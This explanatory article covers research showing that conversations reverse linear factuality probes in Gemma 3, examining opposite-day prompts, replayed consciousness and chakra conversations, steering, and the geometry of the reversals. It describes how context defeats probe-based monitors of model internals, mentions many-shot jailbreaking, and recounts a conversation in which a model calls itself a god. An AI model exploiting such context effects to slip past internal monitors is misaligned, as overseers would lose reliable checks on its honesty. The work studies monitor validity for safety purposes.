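# Why contextual adaptation threatens the construct validity of probes that monitor model internals

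## Probes, activations and construct validity

A probe is a small classifier that scores some property, such as whether a statement is factual or an answer is honest, from the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers use probes to study how models represent information. Some also hope to use them as monitors that could flag a chatbot's answer when the model internally represents it as false, even if the wording shows no sign of this.

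A probe can monitor a model reliably only if its score keeps the same meaning from one use to the next. Researchers usually fit a probe on short, isolated questions, but the monitor may output "factual" when a chatbot is fifty turns into a conversation about its own consciousness. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a conversation can reverse such scores. They described this as a problem of construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is meant to measure.

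### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it carries a list of numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list, so the list is a running sum, known as the residual stream. The list for a given token after a given layer is an activation, written h. In current models, h has thousands of entries.

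The updates depend partly on earlier tokens in the text, so the activation at the word "Yes" reflects the question before it and potentially everything before the question. A probe's input therefore includes information about the context, whether or not the person fitting the probe intended it to.

Lampinen and colleagues used a typical procedure. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They supplied the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token after every layer. Supplying both answers let them compare how the model represents right and wrong answers, regardless of which it would have given on its own.

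A linear probe scores an activation as

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, the score grows as h moves along that direction, and b sets where zero falls. To find w and b, researchers commonly use logistic regression. It converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and then adjusts w and b until the labels on the fitting examples are as probable as possible. Usually a penalty on large weights goes with it, because a model with thousands of entries per activation often leaves many directions that separate a modest set of examples perfectly. A score above zero corresponds to a probability above one half, and the monitor outputs "factual".

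Suppose activations had only two entries and fitting produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. All the numbers here are invented.

| Question and answer | Label | h | Score s | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does sound travel through a vacuum? "No" | factual | (3, 1) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Does sound travel through a vacuum? "Yes" | non-factual | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Are whales mammals? "Yes" | factual | (2, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
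| Are whales mammals? "No" | non-factual | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |

The usual summary of a probe's performance is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The table has four such pairs, and the factual answer scores higher in all of them, so AUROC is 1. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means negative examples tend to score higher than positive ones.

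AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting 5 from every score in the table gives the factual answers −1 and −4 and the non-factual answers −6 and −7. AUROC is still 1, but a monitor with its threshold at zero would now label all four answers non-factual.

### Truth directions and the hope of monitoring from within

The idea that a model might have a direction for truth gained much of its appeal from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It takes each yes/no question twice, once with each answer, and records the two activations. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from one set and the average "No" activation from the other, so that the probe cannot simply detect the answer word. A linear probe then assigns each answer a probability of being true,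 p⁺ and p⁻, and the method looks for the weights that minimise

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rules out the lazy solution of giving every answer a probability of one half.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the resulting probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. A more suggestive result came from a test in which Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's outputs appeared to get worse while something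 inside it stayed right, and the team presented the work as a first step towards finding "what language models know, distinct from what they say".

Minimising the formula yields a direction but does not determine which end of it means "true". Burns and colleagues calculated their accuracy figures using whichever of the two labellings scored better on the test set.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used clean, labelled data consisting of short statements that place a city in a country, translate a Spanish word or compare two numbers. Their preferred method for finding a truth direction was to subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models they studied, probes fitted on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy, which is hard to explain if the probes had learned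 something specific to numbers.

Marks and Tegmark also tested the direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations as it runs and observing its output. In the invented example, adding half of w to the activation (1, 2) gives (2, 1.5) and raises the score from −1 to 1.5. The score would rise for any w, but whether the model's behaviour changes has to be tested. They scaled their direction so that adding it raised the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one, then checked whether the model would label false translations "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-averages direction from city statements and their negations reached 0.85. A logistic-regression direction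 from the same data reached only 0.33, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well.

In one control, they extracted a direction from text that was neither true nor false and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Steering with this direction scored 0.70, even though probes fitted on the same text were poor classifiers of truth. This may be partly because, among the translations, the true statements were also overwhelmingly the probable ones. In any case, an effect on the output shows that a direction matters to the model's computation, but not what it represents. The effect may also be unstable, since Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction can push a model's behaviour in opposite ways at different points in a conversation.

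Evidence that larger models represent truth linearly suggested a simple safety measure. If a model places false content on one side of a known boundary, a monitor could watch for that content and interrupt the conversation. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that they could not distinguish truth from closely related properties, such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because they used only simple and uncontroversial statements.

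### What would make a score a measure of factuality

Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier. Nobody can directly compare an anxiety test with anxiety itself. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as a postulated attribute that a test is supposed to reflect. They argued that construct validation is necessary whenever no available criterion is entirely adequate to define the quality of interest.

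They gave the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation of the scores. But once someone proposes that the test measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations have to be considered. The test might instead measure academic ambition, in which case a financial threat should produce a different result. The investigator therefore looks for evidence that would distinguish between the two explanations. If the scores are unrelated to vocational aims, for instance, ambition becomes a less likely explanation.

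A factuality probe needs construct validation even though a criterion exists for some of its outputs. Whether sound travels through a vacuum can be checked in a textbook, and one can treat the probe purely as a predictor of textbook answers. But a monitor is needed for answers that nobody has checked. For those answers, its output is used to support the claim that the model represents the content as factual, and a textbook is not a criterion for that internal state.

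Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, applies these standards to more than tests of people, using "score" to mean any summary of observed regularities, including those of objects and institutions. Messick also insisted that validity belongs to a score's meaning and uses, not to the test itself. Whether a probe is valid therefore depends on the interpretation and the setting, and both must be specified. Messick called it "a persistent and perennial empirical question" whether a score's meaning carries over to new settings.

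An assessment may be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or it may pick up something extraneous, as when a history exam penalises slow readers. Messick called the second problem construct-irrelevant variance. In work with language models, it often arises from how measures are named. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which is about measures of text in social science, criticises "measurement by renaming", in which researchers take a convenient geometric quantity, such as the distance between two documents' representations, and call it novelty or creativity without checking. A factuality probe has a somewhat better basis because it starts from labelled examples, but its name still comes from those labels.

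#### Reliability and accuracy are different matters

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this framework to machine learning. They separate construct validity from reliability, which concerns whether similar inputs give similar outputs. One of their examples is a New York teacher whose official effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in one year. The score was suspect because teaching rarely changes that fast.

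Language models often show unreliability of this sort. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a finding that their moral judgments shift when an experimenter relabels "Case 1" as "(A)". A probe whose scores reverse over a conversation has a different problem. Running the same transcript through the same model and probe reproduces the reversal, apart from numerical noise, so repeating the measurement will never expose the fault.

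Accuracy on held-out data, the standard test in machine learning, can also fail to reveal poor construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health-care systems that tried to find the patients who most needed extra care by predicting who would cost the most. A model could predict costs accurately on held-out data and still fail to identify those patients, because Black patients with poorer access to care had run up lower costs than white patients with the same needs. In one system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

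*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) illustrates the point for probes with a simple algebraic example. Let T be the target property and N some nuisance property, each equal to 0 or 1. One probe outputs s = T, and another outputs s = T + 0.5N. Every positive example scores at least 1 on the second probe and every negative example at most 0.5, so both probes have an AUROC of 1. However, changing N while holding T fixed changes only the second probe's score.

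Klein then found real probes that behave like this. The probes scored service quality in restaurant reviews and had been fitted on reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed nine times out of ten. Among probes on the model Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically tied with the most accurate one, rewriting only the remarks about food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service.

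#### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for two kinds of evidence that a test measures its intended construct. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other constructs. In one of their cases, three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so what the social subtests had in common was not a separate faculty of social intelligence.

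Campbell and Fiske also placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. This continuum helps in interpreting the results on truth directions. Marks and Tegmark's test of a probe on unseen statements built from the same template is near the reliability end. Testing transfer from numbers to Spanish vocabulary is closer to the validity end, and steering is closer still because it uses the model's output instead of a classifier's labels.

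The experiments also provided some discriminant evidence against the obvious alternative, that a model might represent only how probable a sentence is. Truth and probability correlate at 0.85 among plain statements about cities, but at −0.63 among negated ones, because the model's most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false. On datasets where the two are negatively correlated, probes fitted on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance, and the truth probes generalised far better. This supports the truth interpretation, but only against one rival. None of the statements came at the end of a long conversation, so the experiments could not show whether the direction would keep its meaning there.

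### Measurement invariance

The property that a monitor needs has a name in psychometrics. *Scale length does matter*, a paper on methods for questionnaires, states it plainly: a measure is invariant if a person's score depends only on the underlying construct and not on which group the person belongs to. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* gives a more general definition, due to the psychometrician Mellenbergh, in which any variable can take the place of the group. For a probe that variable is the context. Write s for the score, T for the construct and C for the context. Invariance then requires

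p(s | T = t, C = c) = p(s | T = t)

for every value t of the construct and every context c. Take all the factual answers and plot their scores in an empty context and again after fifty turns. The two distributions should coincide, and the same should hold for the non-factual answers. The average over all answers is free to change, since one conversation may simply contain more falsehoods than another.

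Psychologists seldom test this condition in one go. They typically model each questionnaire item as

score = ν + λT + noise

where λ, the loading, is how strongly the item responds to the construct and ν, the intercept, is the score it gives when the construct is at zero. A thermometer works the same way. Slide its printed scale up by three degrees and ν changes: it still shows correctly that the afternoon was warmer than the morning, but comparisons with another thermometer come out wrong. If the liquid inside expands twice as far per degree, λ changes, and even differences are off.

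*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of survey data, describes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last. These levels can be applied to probes with minor adjustments.

Configural invariance requires the same items to measure the construct in every group. Similarly, a linear probe requires factual and non-factual answers to be linearly separable in every context, although the separating direction may differ between contexts. No linear probe will work in a context where the answers are not linearly separable.

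Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that one unit of the construct means the same everywhere. For a probe, the counterpart is that the same direction w separates the answers in every context. This is looser than the original requirement, because a probe that only has to rank answers still works if the loading shrinks, provided it stays positive and large relative to the noise. If the loading turns negative, AUROC drops below 0.5 and the probe ranks falsehoods above truths.

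Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument* explains that when it fails, people with the same underlying value get different average scores on an item depending on their group. For example, parents of newborns might score higher on a depression questionnaire's tiredness item than other people who are equally depressed. For a probe, scalar invariance requires the same threshold to work in every context. The invented scores in the table failed this requirement when they all fell by 5, which left their ranking unchanged but made every label "non-factual".

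Lin applies the requirement to language models, arguing that researchers who compare scores across systematically varied kinds of prompt may need to establish invariance before treating a difference in scores as a difference in the construct. To establish it, they need at least two contexts, with T known in both. Testing the probe on a held-out tenth of the questions does not help if all the questions come from the same context, because C never varies. Even a score of 99% on such a test would not show whether the equation holds.

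The equation also requires us to decide what T is. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a measurement sometimes changes because the construct itself has changed, as when adults get shorter with age. If T is the truth about the world, no conversation can alter it. Sound still cannot cross a vacuum at turn fifty, so a probe whose score for that answer reverses has failed. If T is instead whatever the model is treating as true at that point, the conversation may well have changed T, and the reversed score could be correct.

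## Experiments in which a conversation reverses a factuality probe

In experiments published in January 2026, Lampinen and colleagues labelled every answer according to the facts, regardless of the conversation, so T is the truth about the world. If a probe's ranking of the two answers to a question reverses, the conversation must have caused it. Most of the experiments use the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, which Google trained as a chat assistant.

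### Measuring a reversal

The team wanted sets of yes/no questions in which the factual answer was "No" as often as "Yes", so that a probe could not gain accuracy just by recognising the word "Yes". They prompted a language model to write questions on a topic, prompted it again to rewrite each question to reverse its factual answer, and then checked the results by hand for ambiguity and balance.

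Generic questions, whose answers no conversation should affect, covered basic science and the model's identity, for example "Are you a large language model?" For each conversation, the team also prepared questions about its topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences). They fitted their probes only on generic questions but tested them on both kinds, in an empty context and again as the conversation went on. The test in an empty context shows whether a probe can handle the topic at all. If it ranks the answers correctly there and reverses them later, the topic's unfamiliarity cannot explain the reversal.

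A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and turn 0 is the empty context. To take a reading, the team appended a question to the conversation so far and recorded the activation at each of the two supplied answers. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, and each activation has 5,376 entries, according to a configuration posted on Hugging Face.

The team fitted a regularised logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions and held out the other 10%. They chose the layer by checking how well the probe classified the held-out questions in an empty context, after a short prompt about "opposite day", and in the conversation under test. This gave the probe an advantage it would not have in practice, because someone monitoring a live chatbot cannot pick the layer after seeing how well the probe performs late in that same conversation. It also means that a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain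 a reversal.

To summarise how well a probe separated the answers, Lampinen and colleagues computed a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the non-factual one. The sum runs over all the questions in a set. Suppose a set has two questions, with these invented scores before and after a conversation:

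| Question | Before: factual, non-factual | Difference | After: factual, non-factual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you experience qualia? | 3, −2 | 5 | −2.5, 1.5 | −4 |
| Do you run on computer hardware? | 2, −1 | 3 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1 |
| Margin | | 8 | | −3 |

The margin has fallen from 8 to −3, although the probe still ranks the answers to the hardware question correctly. A negative margin therefore means that the probe has reversed overall, but it may still rank the answers to some questions correctly. A few questions with large differences can outweigh many with small ones.

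Like AUROC, the margin stays the same if every score falls by the same amount. Since φ = w·h + b, the constant b cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's, leaving w·(h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the two answers. A negative margin shows that metric invariance has failed, but a positive margin does not show that scalar invariance holds.

### Opposite day

The simplest experiment used a three-turn prompt that the researchers wrote by hand. The user says that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted reply plays along by saying that it will not give opposite answers because today is not opposite day. In the two examples that follow, the model is asked whether the Fortune 500 are US companies and replies that they are all based in Antarctica, then says that the Earth is about a million times larger than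 the Sun.

For this experiment, the team fitted the probe only on questions in an empty context. At turn 0, it cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to held-out science questions. The announcement alone substantially weakened the separation, and after the examples the probe scored the non-factual answers higher. A probe for ethics, fitted the same way on yes/no questions about right and wrong, also reversed.

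Gemma's own answers also changed. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% in an empty context to 11.8% on opposite day, as it should when a model follows the user's instructions. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suspected that their probe had never measured factuality. It might instead have measured something closer to which answer the model treats as the correct behaviour. In ordinary use this is also the factual answer, because developers train chat assistants to answer factually.

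The researchers then refitted the factuality probe on generic questions that each appeared both in an empty context and after the opposite-day prompt, with the same factual labels in both. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would classify the empty-context examples correctly but get most of the opposite-day ones wrong, so the regression needed a direction that worked for both. The refit produced such a direction, and the researchers used this more robust version in their main experiments on conversations.

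The later results are more informative because the team refitted the probe. If they had kept the original, a sceptic could have blamed any reversal on the weakness that opposite day had already exposed. The new direction does not reverse even when Gemma answers almost everything wrongly on request, although the added examples rule out only one alternative to factuality as the property the probe tracks.

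### Replayed conversations about consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues next presented Gemma with two long conversations as though it had taken part in them. One came from *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024), which studies two long exchanges between Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Murray Shanahan, who also co-authored the probe experiments. The team used part of the exchange about consciousness and changed the names so that the text referred to Gemma. The full exchange took place in March 2024 and ran to 49 turns and about 43,000 words. Shanahan opened by pretending to whisper, assured Claude that nobody would see its reply if it whispered too, and asked for a story about its situation. Claude wrote about "Charlie", an AI assistant who longs to engage with people more freely. When Shanahan then asked about Claude's own consciousness,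 Claude replied that it was uncertain, but that it experienced sensations that were perhaps comparable to emotions.

They generated the other conversation with Gemini, another Google model. In it, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (centres of energy in the body, according to several Indian religious traditions) and eventually calls itself a god.

In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly constant, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic went from positive to negative. The sturdier probe came to rank the wrong answers about consciousness and chakras above the right ones, but still ranked answers about sound and vacuums correctly.

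The researchers also measured how often Gemma itself answered correctly:

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

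In the two long conversations, Gemma's answers and representations changed together. On general facts, its accuracy held at 95.0% and the probe separated the answers as well as before. On the topic of the conversation, accuracy fell below one half and the probe's margin turned negative. In the opposite day experiment, by contrast, the sturdier probe still separated the answers even though Gemma got most of them wrong. A monitor designed to catch that kind of disagreement between answers and representations would have found little of it in the long conversations.

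The table also includes an exception to the claim that generic questions are safe. Accuracy on questions about the model's identity, which belong to the generic set, fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after the chakras conversation. In that conversation the model declares itself a god, which presumably bears on whether it is a large language model, even if the question never comes up. The effect can evidently spread beyond the explicit topic, so it may be hard to predict which questions a conversation will affect.

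When the team plotted the factual and non-factual answers separately, they found another change that the margin does not show. In the consciousness conversation, besides the reversal, the scores of all answers drifted somewhat towards the non-factual side, so the threshold would have been unreliable there too.

In both conversations, the original probe, trained without opposite-day examples, behaved much like the sturdier one, so training on inverted answers had brought little protection. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had more success with a similar method on the same Gemma model. Some of their training questions came with an instruction to answer wrongly, and they labelled both the right and the wrong answers according to the facts. They then tested the probe on prompts that assigned the model a persona, such as a flat-earther. It reached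 an AUROC of 0.945 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the persona, and 0.900 when both followed the persona's prompt. But they tested only single-turn chats, and a persona assigned in one sentence may disrupt a probe less than one that develops over a long conversation.

### What in a conversation shifts the readings

Another model had written Gemma's side of both conversations, which might have put Gemma in an unnatural position. The team therefore repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, changing the user's messages only where those replies made it necessary. The readings for consciousness questions reversed again, in much the same way. Evidently, having such a conversation in the context is enough to reverse them, whoever wrote it.

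Both conversations pushed steadily in one direction, so it is unclear whether the readings follow the accumulated text or the position the model is currently taking. A further experiment helps to separate the two by using a script, written by a large language model, in which two copies of a model argue for and against their being conscious. After a few turns, Gemma's factuality readings swung back and forth depending on which side it was playing. Accumulated text alone would not produce these swings, because earlier messages stay in the context. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the pattern as role play rather than a lasting change in what the model believes.

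If role matters this much, the same ideas should have less effect when the model presents them as fiction. The team tested this with two exchanges in which the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model supplies one. They generated the stories with Gemini 2.5 and edited them by hand to fit this format. Gemma's readings hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the Sun. They shifted somewhat more after a story about a language model that gains consciousness and has the same name as the model under test, but still far less than after the conversations.

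The story about the conscious model is the more useful comparison because it has the same subject as the consciousness conversation. The subject alone evidently does not produce a full reversal. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fictional frame, because in the conversations the model speaks as itself and commits further to its claims as the exchange continues, whereas it writes each story in response to an explicit request. A closer test would use the same sentences in both settings and vary only whether the model asserts them or attributes them to a character.

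#### An added turn of self-criticism

The last variation tested whether a reversal can be undone. The team added one turn to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user reveals that the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review the whole conversation and report anything problematic. In the scripted reply, the model admits to having reinforced misleading ideas and gives examples.

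This moved the readings for chakras questions a long way back towards the correct answers, but the margin did not return to above chance. That may be partly because the false claims remain in the context after the model has disowned them, though the experiment does not establish this.

The extra turn also unexpectedly shrank the margin for generic questions, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The researchers suggest that a model acting as its own critic may become less confident in its subsequent answers, but they leave this hypothesis to future work. This is a second case, after opposite day, in which the probe's readings and the model's answers did not change together. Here the readings got worse without a corresponding change in the answers.

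### Other layers, models and methods

Even if the representation of factuality reverses at one layer, it might be stable at another. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis at other layers, using the final turn of each conversation. Factuality became reliably decodable at around layers 24 to 26 of Gemma's 62. The reversals appeared at the same point and persisted through the later layers, though their size varied somewhat. They were steadier for chakras than for consciousness. No layer they examined yielded a probe that was both accurate on generic questions and unaffected by the conversation.

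The smaller 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and its readings had clearly reversed by the end of the conversations. The 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change, which may be an effect of size itself or of the model making poorer use of a long context. Both explanations suggest that the problem will not disappear as models improve. The researchers connect the problem to earlier evidence that larger models adapt more readily to their context. This makes larger models better at learning new tasks from examples in the prompt, but also easier to manipulate by many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

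Reversals over long conversations have been shown only in Gemma 3, but the opposite-day prompt also reversed probes for factuality and ethics in Qwen3 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, though the results were noisier. The team could not repeat the longer experiments on Qwen3 because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty context, about as well as guessing, so there was no reliable starting point from which to measure a reversal. Qwen3 was also weaker on the simpler questions, with 75% to 86% correct on generic facts and model identity.

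#### Contrast-consistent search

All the probes described so far were trained with labels. Contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues, finds a direction without labels, and their probe on UnifiedQA had remained accurate after a series of wrongly answered questions. Lampinen and colleagues reimplemented the method at the middle layer of Gemma, ran it 100 times, and kept the 70 runs that correctly classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions.

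These probes, trained without labels, were less stable than the supervised probes in this comparison. In an empty context, they usually did better than chance on questions about consciousness and chakras. After the conversations, they were often at or below chance on those questions. They also frequently did worse than chance on generic questions, which the supervised probes still classified correctly.

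The scoring may partly explain the contrast with the earlier result. Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two labellings was more accurate, so their accuracy could never fall below 50%, and a complete reversal would have counted as perfect performance. Their probe may well have been stable anyway. Lampinen and colleagues kept only runs that got the generic questions right, which fixed the "true" end of the direction before they looked at the conversations. The misleading text was also quite different, because Burns and colleagues used a handful of wrong answers to unrelated questions, which does not give a model much of a role to play.

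### Steering before and after a conversation

In the main experiments, the researchers supplied the "Yes" or "No" and read the activation at that token, which comes too late to influence the choice of answer. They therefore needed another direction to study interventions. Using generic questions in an empty context and after the opposite-day prompt, they fitted regressions to predict from the activation at the token just before the answer whether it would be "Yes" or "No". They then steered Gemma along the resulting direction as it answered questions about consciousness and chakras, both in an empty context and after the relevant conversation.

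In an empty context, steering had roughly the intended effect and pushed Gemma towards answering "Yes" to every question. This does not make the model more truthful, since the correct answer to half the questions is "No". After the chakras conversation, the same intervention pushed Gemma towards "No", but in the consciousness conversation the effect kept its usual direction throughout. An engineer who tested the intervention only on the consciousness conversation might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that it was safe to use in long contexts.

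The result also shows that a probe's reversal does not predict the effect of steering. The readings for the factuality of answers reversed in both conversations, but the effect of steering changed in only one. These findings are compatible because the experiments used different directions at different positions in the text.

### Limits of the experiments

The evidence covers few conversations, largely because each one needs its own set of questions. It also covers few concepts, and the team tested ethics only on opposite day, so the reversals over longer conversations concern only factuality. The team deliberately chose dramatic conversations, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a reversal would occur in everyday use, such as a long programming session.

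The experiments do not test the causal role of the main direction, because the team read the activation after the answer. The steering experiments do not test it either, because they used another direction at an earlier position. Lampinen and colleagues add that merely asking a question may shift the model's representations, for instance by changing the role the model is playing. The readings would then partly reflect the test itself.

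The labels for the consciousness questions are also disputed. In an empty context, Gemma represents the claim that it lacks qualia as more factual than the claim that it has them, and the experiment counts a move away from such denials as a move towards falsehood. But whether a language model could be conscious is contested. Shanahan and Singler saw little argument or evidence that would justify taking Claude's claims about its own consciousness seriously, yet they deliberately took no firm stance on how to interpret them. A critic could say that the conversation moved Gemma from one defensible position to another. Even in an empty context, Gemma's answers disagreed with the labels on 13.6% of the consciousness questions.

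The researchers included the chakras conversation to obtain less ambiguous answers, which it should provide, since few people would defend a chatbot's claim to be a god. Gemma answered 77.8% of the chakras questions correctly before the conversation and none correctly after it, and the probe's ranking also reversed. Doubts about machine consciousness cannot explain these results.

The experiments also leave the mechanism unknown. A negative margin means that w·(h⁺ − h⁻), summed over the questions, has changed sign while w stayed fixed. The activations must therefore have moved relative to the probe, but several kinds of movement could produce the same margin.

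## Three geometric changes that can reverse a probe's score

A conversation can change a model's activations in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can shift all of them by the same offset, rotate the axis that separates true from false for all contents, or leave that axis in place and move the answers to particular questions from one side to the other. Any of these can produce contextual reassignment, in which text in the context window alone changes which contents fall on a probe's "factual" side. But they cause different errors, and a fix for one may not help with another.

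### The algebra of a single question

For one question, let v be the activation for the factual answer minus the activation for the non-factual one. The question then contributes w·v to the factuality margin, and

w·v = |w| |v| cos θ

where |w| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists, pictured as arrows, and θ is the angle between them. Lengths are never negative, so the sign depends on the angle alone. Below 90 degrees the factual answer scores higher, at 90 degrees the two answers tie, and beyond 90 degrees the non-factual answer scores higher. If v merely gets shorter, the two scores move closer together but keep their order.

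The invented probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For the question about sound in a vacuum, v is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1), so w·v = 5. For the question about whales, v is (2, 2) − (0, 1) = (2, 1), so w·v = 3. The margin is 8.

Now suppose a conversation adds the same list c = (−2, 1) to every activation. Because w·c = −5, every score falls by 5, which is the uniform fall described earlier. An offset like this can reverse the label that a fixed threshold gives a single answer, but it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. It can't reverse the order of a pair because c cancels in the difference: (h⁺ + c) − (h⁻ + c) is still v. Adjusting b is enough to correct the labels.

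Turning the axis is more serious. Suppose every v turns anticlockwise while the midpoint of each pair of answers stays fixed. After a quarter-turn, v for the sound question is (1, 2) and w·v is 0, so the probe gives both answers the same score. For whales, v is (−1, 2) and w·v is already −4. After a half-turn, the two products are −5 and −3, and the probe ranks the answers to both questions wrongly. Changing b can't fix this, but replacing w with −w separates the answers perfectly.

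Finally, suppose a long conversation casts the model as a sailor who insists that whales are fish. The two answers to the whale question swap activations, so "Yes" is now at (0, 1) and "No" is at (2, 2). Then v is (−2, −1) and w·v is −3, while w·v for the sound question stays at 5. The margin over both questions is 2, which is still positive even though the probe now labels a falsehood "factual". A new direction would have to keep the ranking for the sound question and reverse it for the whale question. Whether one exists depends on what else the activations contain.

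| Change | w·v, sound | w·v, whales | Margin | Labels with the threshold at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 8 | all correct |
| Common offset | 5 | 3 | 8 | all "non-factual" |
| Half-turn of the axis | −5 | −3 | −8 | all wrong |
| Whale answers change sides | 5 | −3 | 2 | right for sound, wrong for whales |

The last two rows describe the same change for the whale question alone, since both replace v with −v. Distinguishing them requires asking other questions in the same context.

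### Which change fits the conversations

Lampinen and colleagues included such questions in their experiments. At the end of the conversations about consciousness and chakras, one probe still separated the answers to generic questions but reversed the answers to questions about the conversation's topic.

A common offset cannot have made the topic's margin negative, because it cancels when the margin is calculated. A general drift towards agreement cannot have done so either. If a conversation raised the score of every "Yes" relative to every "No", it would add some amount to w·v wherever the factual answer is "Yes" and subtract the same amount wherever it is "No". The question sets contain equal numbers of each, so these changes would cancel in the sum.

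Turning the whole axis does not fit the results either. If all the questions share one axis and w lies along it, turning the axis by some angle multiplies every question's w·v by the cosine of that angle. The generic margin stayed roughly constant, so the cosine must have stayed close to 1. The topic margin should then have stayed roughly constant too, but it became negative. The remaining explanation fits best, which is that answers on the topic changed sides along an axis that stayed roughly in place.

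This is an inference from the margins, since Lampinen and colleagues did not measure the angles. Its weakest assumption is the shared axis. In the invented example, v for the sound question lies exactly along w, but v for the whale question starts 53 degrees away, so turning it more than 37 degrees further from w reverses its score. Turning both by 53 degrees leaves the sound question at 3 and takes the whale question to −1.4. If the consciousness questions also started at a wide angle to the probe, a moderate turn common to all questions could have reversed them first. But a turn of that size should also have noticeably shrunk the generic margin, just as it reduces the sound question's score from 5 to 3. Anyone with the recorded activations could settle this by comparing each question's v before and after the conversation.

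These changes can occur together. An offset shifts the average of a pair's two scores, while a change in v alters the difference between them. The drift towards "non-factual" in the consciousness conversation therefore looks like an offset on top of the reversal. Moving the threshold would have corrected the drift but left the scores in the wrong order.

Opposite day looks more like a rotation of the axis, since the generic questions themselves reversed on the probe fitted only in an empty context. But it can't have been an exact 180-degree rotation. If every v had become −v, no direction could have had a positive dot product with v both before and after, and refitting the probe produced a direction that worked in both contexts. Some part of the difference between factual and non-factual answers must therefore have remained after the instruction.

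### Angles with and without a passage

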